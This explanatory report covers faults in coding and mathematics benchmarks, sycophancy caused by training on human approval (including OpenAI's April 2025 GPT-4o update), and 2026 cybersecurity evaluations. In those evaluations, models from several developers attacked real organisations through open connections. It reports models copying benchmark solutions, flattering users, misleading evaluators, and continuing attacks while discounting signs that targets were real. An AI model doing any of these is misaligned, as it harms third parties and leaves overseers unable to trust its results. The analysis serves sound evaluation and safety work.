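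Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that most of these tests were meant to confirm one particular repair, not to accept every repair that works. The benchmark's creators, not the developers who wrote the tests, made the error when they used them to grade other people's solutions. This is a rule-based mistake, like the one involving the factory's 5 mm rule.

### The highest score an honest solver could expect

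59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is 82 / 500 = 16.4% of the benchmark. Suppose that those 82 reject every correct solution and that the other 418 are sound. A solver that always writes correct code, but doesn't know the tests, would then score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

This ceiling is only approximate. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, and any faulty ones among them could lower it. They probably contain far fewer faults than the 138 it did audit, which it chose because o3 often failed them, so it would be wrong to apply 59.4% to all 500. The ceiling could also be higher, because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a solver may happen to pick the name or wording that a strict test requires.

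A score well above 84% could therefore mean that the solver guesses programmers' habits well, that the auditors were too harsh, or that the solver had prior information about what the tests required. OpenAI found signs of the last when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of when the project had introduced it. OpenAI also probed three models from different companies, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their original fixes. Scores below 84% can include such passes too, so a score of 80% doesn't prove that the model solved only sound problems.

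### Why three reviewers missed the faults

The numbers allow a rough estimate of how often the 2024 reviewers overlooked a fault. OpenAI removed about 1,160 problems. If all of those were faulty and 82 others slipped through, the screening missed

82 / (1,160 + 82) ≈ 6.6%

of the faulty problems. Three independent reviewers would miss about that many if each overlooked 40% of them, since 0.4³ = 0.064. If some of the removed problems were in fact sound, as OpenAI expected, the reviewers did even worse. The other possibility is dependence, with all three reviewers missing the same hard-to-see faults.

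Some evidence suggests that reviewers share blind spots. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes recurring errors in human ratings of such problems. Reviewers rated tests as adequate when the tests required an exact error message that the description didn't give, and they rated descriptions as clear when the key information was behind a web link. A reviewer who can see the test or open the link can easily forget that the solver can't.

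The 2024 reviewers could also learn little about the tests from models' attempts. When Verified was released, GPT-4o solved only 33.2% of it, so a failed attempt was usually better evidence of a weak model than of a faulty test. By 2026, auditors could examine 64 attempts by a much stronger model, and a solution that looks right but fails is a good clue that the test is faulty.

Earlier approval may have made the benchmark look more reliable than it was. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5–10% of the problems were flawed, because the projects' maintainers had accepted every repair and three reviewers had then checked every problem. But maintainers decide whether a repair is good for their project, and they have no reason to check whether its tests would accept a different repair. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified*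 page.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. For each task, people wrote a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces, which should reduce guesswork. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

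OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a coding benchmark are broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running code and reading files, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

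Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. Some instructions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed to the wrong behaviour. OpenAI traces these faults to the source material. Programmers had written the issues and tests to collaborate, often over long discussions, so the material didn't always form a self-contained task.

The best models had already scored 80.3%, above the ceiling of about 75–77% that the two reviews would imply. The ceiling calculation counts only the tasks that might reject correct work, which were 23.3% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 24.7% in the engineers'. It leaves out tasks with lax tests (4.1% and 9.4%, respectively) because those tests don't stop a correct solution from passing.

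Copying probably explains part of the excess. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Scale AI and a partner company found a similar problem when they repaired the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those results held up once the researchers blocked its access to GitHub, which hosts the projects.

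Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped another 89, for a total of 66%. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 228 of the repairs mainly addressed the grading software or the environment it ran in. The main fault in 141 tasks was a test that required something the instructions didn't state. In one, the instructions said to fall back on a folder's name, and two AI systems answered "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample" because the original fix cut off the ending. Another 15 tasks had instructions that contradicted the tests. These 156 tasks make up 21% of the benchmark, close to the 23–25% implied by OpenAI's reviews.

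Dan and colleagues also had a second engineer check each edit to a task's instructions. This engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote a solution from the edited instructions alone. They kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check is much better than having someone read the task and answer side by side, because an engineer who hasn't seen the answer can't unknowingly use it to fill gaps in the instructions. Claude Opus 5 later solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so few of them can still be impossible.

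### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days. A program compares each answer with the key, so a mistake in the problem's statement, the key or the program can make the problem faulty. The benchmark's announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), said that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. By then, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

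The true share of faulty problems was probably much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with a human review to follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed the next month, a total of 147 out of 350, or 42%. If every one of those faults caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version.

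Epoch's summary doesn't divide the 147 by type, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes three earlier faults. One was in the grading program, and after fixing it Epoch gave five model versions credit for answers they had already submitted. Another was in a problem's statement. The third was a misstated public problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the answer key evidently gave the answer to the question the problem's author had meant to ask.

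Reviewers probably missed so many errors partly because solving such a problem again from scratch takes a lot of work. A mathematician who reads the author's solution instead may accept the same wrong step. Authors also chose large numbers or complicated expressions as answers to prevent guessing, so one missing term in a formula can change the whole result. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". None of the six models that Epoch tested for the 2024 announcement solved more than 2% of the problems, so a model's failure did not show whether the problem was hard or the answer key was wrong.

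For a later set of 68 problems, Epoch AI asks for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This removes the need for an answer key, but someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. Epoch used AI to translate 18 of them and warns that there may be errors.

### Who has confirmed the audits

| Benchmark | Auditor | Share found faulty | Outside checks |
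| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which had run the original screening | at least 16% | Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | about 30% | Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35%; its maker repaired or dropped 66%, for a wider range of faults |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, its maker | 42% | no published outside audit found |

Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, used two language models to assess from each task's description and tests whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models flagged it. On tasks held back for validation, this method caught 89% of those that human audits had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine. Many of the validation labels came from OpenAI's 2024 reviewers and one of the two models was OpenAI's, so this confirmation is not wholly independent.

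The researchers' other experiment is stronger evidence. They had a language model loosen the strict requirements in the flagged Verified tasks, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed, and 61% passed. Some of those may be wrong solutions that the looser tests let in, since 29% of failed solutions also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

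The share of Pro tasks that outsiders reject also depends on how much evidence they require. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed only the 113 of 731 tasks (15%) with published evidence of a fault. All but one of the 113 came from an audit separate from OpenAI's.

Outsiders can examine much less of FrontierMath. Only 12 of its problems are public, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 core problems. Epoch can't share those without OpenAI's written permission.

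### How faulty tests distort judgments of reliability

When scores are near the maximum, a faulty benchmark makes progress look slower than it is. When the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, the failure rate fell from 25.1% to 19.1%, or by about a quarter. If 16.4 points of both failure rates came from problems that nobody could pass, the models' own failures fell from 8.7% to 2.7%, or by more than two-thirds. Some models did pass faulty problems, so the real change is uncertain. OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming able to work autonomously, which it treats as a safety risk, so a score that is too low could delay precautions.

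Rerunning a faulty test doesn't help, since a correct solution fails it every time. The ranking of models may stay the same if they all lose points on the same problems. Epoch found that all scores rose on the corrected FrontierMath, while the rankings stayed similar. Memorised answers are a greater threat to rankings, because they give extra points to whichever model was trained on more of the benchmark.

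Lax tests, by contrast, inflate scores. *TestJack* (2026) reports that a recheck of passing solutions rejected 7.6% of them on Verified and 29.2% on Pro, which lowered the overall pass rate in its Pro runs from 51.4% to 36.4%. Correcting a Pro score only for overly strict tests could therefore make it less accurate.

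## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on human approval

Coding benchmarks have tests and mathematics benchmarks have answer keys, but much of what people ask chatbots for, such as advice on a quarrel, has neither. Developers therefore train models partly on people's judgments of their answers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case notes that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who evaluate it, making its answers look better without improving them.

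### From paired answers to a reward

The standard method for training on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

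They then fit the reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score, or reward. Nobody tells it what score an answer deserves. The developers adjust it until the differences between its scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the most common version, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in reward, d = R(A) − R(B):

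P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%. The formula also works in reverse. If a share p of raters prefers A, the fitted difference is

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person looks at most of these answers, so whatever the reward model has learned from the raters, good or bad, affects all of them. Developers also penalise the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard result for this trade-off. Ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βR), where R is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

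### Random errors and shared preferences

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the better of two answers. The reward difference is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 in its favour. Now suppose that hurried clicking flips 20% of all choices at random. The better answer keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of the other answer's:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The reward difference falls to ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75 but stays positive, so training still favours the better answer. Random flips would eliminate the difference only if they affected 50% of choices.

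In another case, all raters click the button they intend to, but 60% prefer a flattering wrong answer to a correct one. The reward model then scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Adding more raters doesn't help, just as it doesn't when labellers follow the same wrong instruction, and only makes the developer more confident in the wrong reward.

Training can also turn a modest majority into near-certainty. The table shows the formula's results for a model that initially gives the answer named in the heading 30% of the time and the other answer 70%.

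| β | Better answer, no flips (d = 1.39) | Better answer, 20% random flips (d = 0.75) | Flattering wrong answer (d = 0.41) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 63% | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95% | 76% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 96% |

With strong training, the random flips do almost no harm, while the 60% preference produces a model that flatters 96% of the time. Real training only approximates the formula. Shapira and colleagues also note that the shift is small when the model is already almost certain of its answer, because there is little probability left to move. In their experiments, though, reward differences that favoured agreement were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

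### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of the case. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

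Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the update.

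The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, when some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

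### Users' errors and OpenAI's errors

A user who presses thumbs-up because an answer was pleasant is giving an honest report and wasn't asked to check facts, so the click isn't an error in the sense used here. Users did make an error of judgment if they approved an answer because they believed its unfounded praise or took its agreement as a sign that they were right. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how often this happened.

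OpenAI decided how much weight to give users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training. It had a sensible reason to use them, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a signal that is good at finding bad answers isn't necessarily good at ranking pleasant ones, and assuming that it is resembles the rule-based mistake with the factory's 5 mm limit. The weighting was another design decision that users couldn't see or correct. OpenAI hasn't published the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks and how much from the other changes.

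OpenAI made a separate error in deciding to release the update. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model trained to win users' approval will probably do well on these tests even if the approval is misplaced, so the tests are not an independent check on the training. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were more valuable than they seemed because they came from a different source.

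The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. A company that held back every update a tester found odd would release very few, and OpenAI had two sets of good results in favour of releasing this one. It has since called the release "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the quantitative results are good. People will still have to decide how strong an impression must be to block a launch.

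### Raters' preference for agreement

Researchers knew about the risk well before 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, they responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

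To find out whether raters encouraged this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowd workers' choices published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and a statistical model then predicted the workers' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The workers also tended to prefer truthful answers.

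A further test used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. Crowd workers chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed with the misconception. To make the agreeing reply unusually persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride at stake, but they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

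Sharma and colleagues gave the same replies to the reward model used to train Claude 2. That reward model had been trained partly on human choices. It scored the sycophantic reply above a correction that gave no reasons 95% of the time, though part of that gap may reflect a tendency to score fuller answers higher. When the correction included an explanation, the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

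Training on such a reward doesn't always make every form of sycophancy worse. When the researchers used this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the model repeated users' mistakes less often. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 repeated them more often and shifted its feedback further towards the user's opinion.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains public votes on answers from competing models, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries.

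| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | No difference | Preferred answer agreed less | Implied reward for agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

The last column is a rough calculation that applies the preference formula to the pairs that differed in agreement and ignores everything else about the answers. In the first two collections, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of those pairs, close to the 60% in the earlier example. But the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with true factual claims. For false claims about morals or relationships, answers that agreed more led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

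Training could therefore go wrong even if no rater made an error. If most users in the data are right, raters who reward agreement are usually right too, but the reward model may still learn to reward agreement itself. It would then give high scores to answers that agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the data to test it.

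### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can also miss wrong answers, and training may make the errors harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 hired evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

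The reading task used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. The programming task rewarded passing the two easiest tests of each program, because a trial had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' overall error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
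| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups while the models' accuracy barely changed. In one setup, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. They were still making an effort, since the reading evaluators used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after RLHF, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. After training, the reading model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programs were harder to read, but faulty ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

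Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since criticized the study's training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by sounding right. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems. Wen told the critics that withholding the story from the reward models followed earlier work, in which human judges hadn't seen the whole story either, but the original paper doesn't mention the choice.

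Chandna and colleagues reran the setup with the general reward, using full stories, a newer language model and some smaller corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts alone therefore don't explain the original result, which may also have depended on the older model.

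The critics didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so the table still describes what happened when people judged those particular models, but it is weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They regard paid annotators' ratings as a different case. Users may be judging advice about their own lives, while an annotator usually has less reason to want a particular answer.

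### Sycophancy in newer models

More recent experiments suggest that the preference for agreement persists when people ask chatbots about their own problems. In *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on AI flattery, Lee (2026) describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for advice and compared the replies with people's. People endorsed the user's conduct in 39% of cases, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The models sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit posts in which most commenters had blamed the writer.

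In the same study's experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. A company that chose between models by counting such reactions would tend to choose the flattering one, as OpenAI did.

However, models now differ widely in how often they give unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, messages designed to invite it, and the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The messages were artificial, so these rates don't show how often the models flatter real users.

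Memory can increase sycophancy after training. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. These results fit OpenAI's 2025 observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence that it generally did.

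### Better raters, written criteria and help from AI

The most direct remedy is to use raters who can tell when an answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct, and accuracy improved while the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. For most questions, the nearest substitute for this check is a group of experts with no time limit, which the researchers consider too expensive for large-scale training. Experts can also share blind spots, as the developers who screened SWE-bench did, and a request for advice on a quarrel may have no correct answer.

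Developers can instead write down what a good answer looks like and have people or an AI judge apply the criteria. This makes ratings more consistent, but any error in the criteria is repeated across the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked the language model Claude Opus to write criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

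They then trained versions of a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that applied either these criteria or criteria for the opposite value. For all 20 values, the version trained on the original criteria agreed inappropriately more often, at an average of 39.9% against 36.9%. The gap is small, and the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to produce one. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. A developer could catch the social harmony problem by reading the criteria, but would find it harder to spot a preference hidden in thousands of clicks.

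AI can also help human raters by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies of such help had tried it on errors subtle enough to mislead people. An AI grader like the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues used could also search preference data for rewards given to unwarranted agreement before training begins. On 299 examples, their grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The three had discussed their disagreements before settling their labels, so agreement may be lower with raters who work alone. A grader that shares the raters' misconceptions would miss the same errors.

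Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They derive a correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. The correction isn't designed to remove sycophancy that existed before RLHF. It also penalizes agreement with false beliefs, so someone has to determine which of the users' beliefs are false.

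Telling a chatbot not to merely agree can also help. In a Georgia Tech simulation, this instruction cut replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%, according to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), an article on why people choose agreeable AI. But users may not want a chatbot that challenges them. The same article describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies, while those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to come back. The third chatbot, a popular model with no special instructions, had effects close to those of the one that agreed.

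## Configuration mistakes by AI developers in 2025 and 2026

In a configuration mistake, a system runs with a setting that the people responsible don't know about, such as a disabled filter or an open network connection. Such a mistake is usually a latent condition. OpenAI made a different kind of error with the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, because it trained the model with the settings it intended, but they were the wrong ones.

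On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection.

### An open connection and a false statement

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a piece of information hidden in a simulated network. Developers use them before a release to measure how well a model can hack, so the models run without the usual filters and monitoring against misuse. The safety of the test therefore depends heavily on isolating the network.

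Irregular, a security-testing company, had built the environments for these tests, and the machines in them had live internet access. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection until July. Neither Anthropic's post nor Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains what each company thought the other had set up.

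Irregular's engineers made a second error when they gave a fictional target company a name that matched a real domain. They usually check for such overlaps but missed this one because the domain was little known. The name would have been harmless in a sealed network, but the connection was open, and a model attacked the real company in four runs of one test and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found.

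The name doesn't explain the other two incidents, which took place in different scenarios. Irregular said the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three scenarios.

### Why nobody noticed for months

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began to look for such cases only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

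The office of US Representative Casar wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The later discovery of a fourth incident supports that criticism. Staff found it in August, in a set of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) that the July search had missed. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

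Anthropic says the two companies could have caught the problem by testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs in real time, or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. In a security drive that began in April, the company had set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For most evaluations, Anthropic only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

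A sample was unlikely to find the problem. The July search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six of them led to the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. If reviewers had examined a random 5% of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Even then, a reviewer would have had to recognise the real attack. Irregular points out that logs of a simulated attack are full of suspicious activity by design, and that the real attacks usually came late, after hundreds of steps. Checking the configuration would have been far more effective. The attacks were rare, but the connection was presumably open in every run of a misconfigured environment, so trying to reach an outside address once before the first run would probably have revealed the open connection.

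The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that lasted days rather than months. During its cybersecurity tests, models from two developers went beyond the permitted targets. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access for the tests, so it had a reason to monitor the connection. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the two developers, the tests started on 25 July and AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

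### One contractor and four developers

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and all three had incidents in its environments. In OpenAI's case, a model mistook a real website for the fictional target because the names matched, as in Anthropic's first incident.

Meta blamed the contractor, with its spokesperson saying that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given the model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) was not satisfied with that explanation, and its letter to Meta's chief executive questioned Meta's own containment, its detection of unusual activity, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

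Google's model entered three companies' systems in May. The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google made this public only after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. Google said the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Google had informed the three companies and the federal authorities.

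| Developer | Learned of the incidents | Public disclosure | First public explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 24 July; August for the January case | 30 July; 9 September for the January case | a misunderstanding with its testing partner |
| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | a misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | late July | 5 August | a misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | late July | 18 September | an open connection in Irregular's test; the model "acted appropriately" |

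Irregular built the environments and chose the name, so it was in the best position to prevent both errors. But the decision to test a model without its usual safeguards is the developer's, and Anthropic also supplied the prompt that contained the false statement and could have read the transcripts. Irregular says that its customers' evaluations typically have a 48–72 hour turnaround. In human reliability analysis, this time pressure is a performance shaping factor (PSF), and the developers' release schedules probably contribute to it.

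Splitting a job between two companies can also lead each to skip a check because it assumes the other has done it. Suppose each company would overlook an open connection 10% of the time. If both check independently, they both miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, but if neither checks, they miss it every time. The published accounts don't establish that this happened, but it would fit Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding.

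Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible rule for prevention because it keeps checks from being missed when each side assumes the other has done them, though it would be too generous to Irregular as a verdict on who was at fault. Meta's statement may be accurate about where the fault arose, but it doesn't explain why Meta didn't find it.

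Four developers used the same contractor, Irregular, so its errors affected all of them, but one discovery could also alert them all. Anthropic notified Irregular, which notified OpenAI two days later. The Record noted that Irregular's account doesn't specify the total number of incidents, so outsiders still can't tell how far the problem went.

### What the open connection explains and what it doesn't

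In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure occurs when the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argued that the prompt ruled out internet access and asked for an attack, so the models could reasonably treat any target they found as part of the exercise. Irregular similarly maintains that the main incident reveals nothing notable about the behaviour of any particular model.

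Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents in an assessment published on 9 September, which attributes them partly to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The company also conceded that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed.

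Much of the new evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from some point in a recorded transcript, change the information it is given, and see whether it acts differently. The results differed among the three models involved in the July disclosure.

Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. This suggests that the model could recognise the clues but discounted them during the task.

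Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it, because the name matched and the test machine could reach it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The two setup errors therefore explain more of this incident than of the one involving Mythos 5, although Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption.

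The third model, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. But it continued in most of the reruns, so stopping the first time may have been luck. This result also weakens Google's argument. Three runs in which a model stopped are reassuring but too few to establish how often it would stop.

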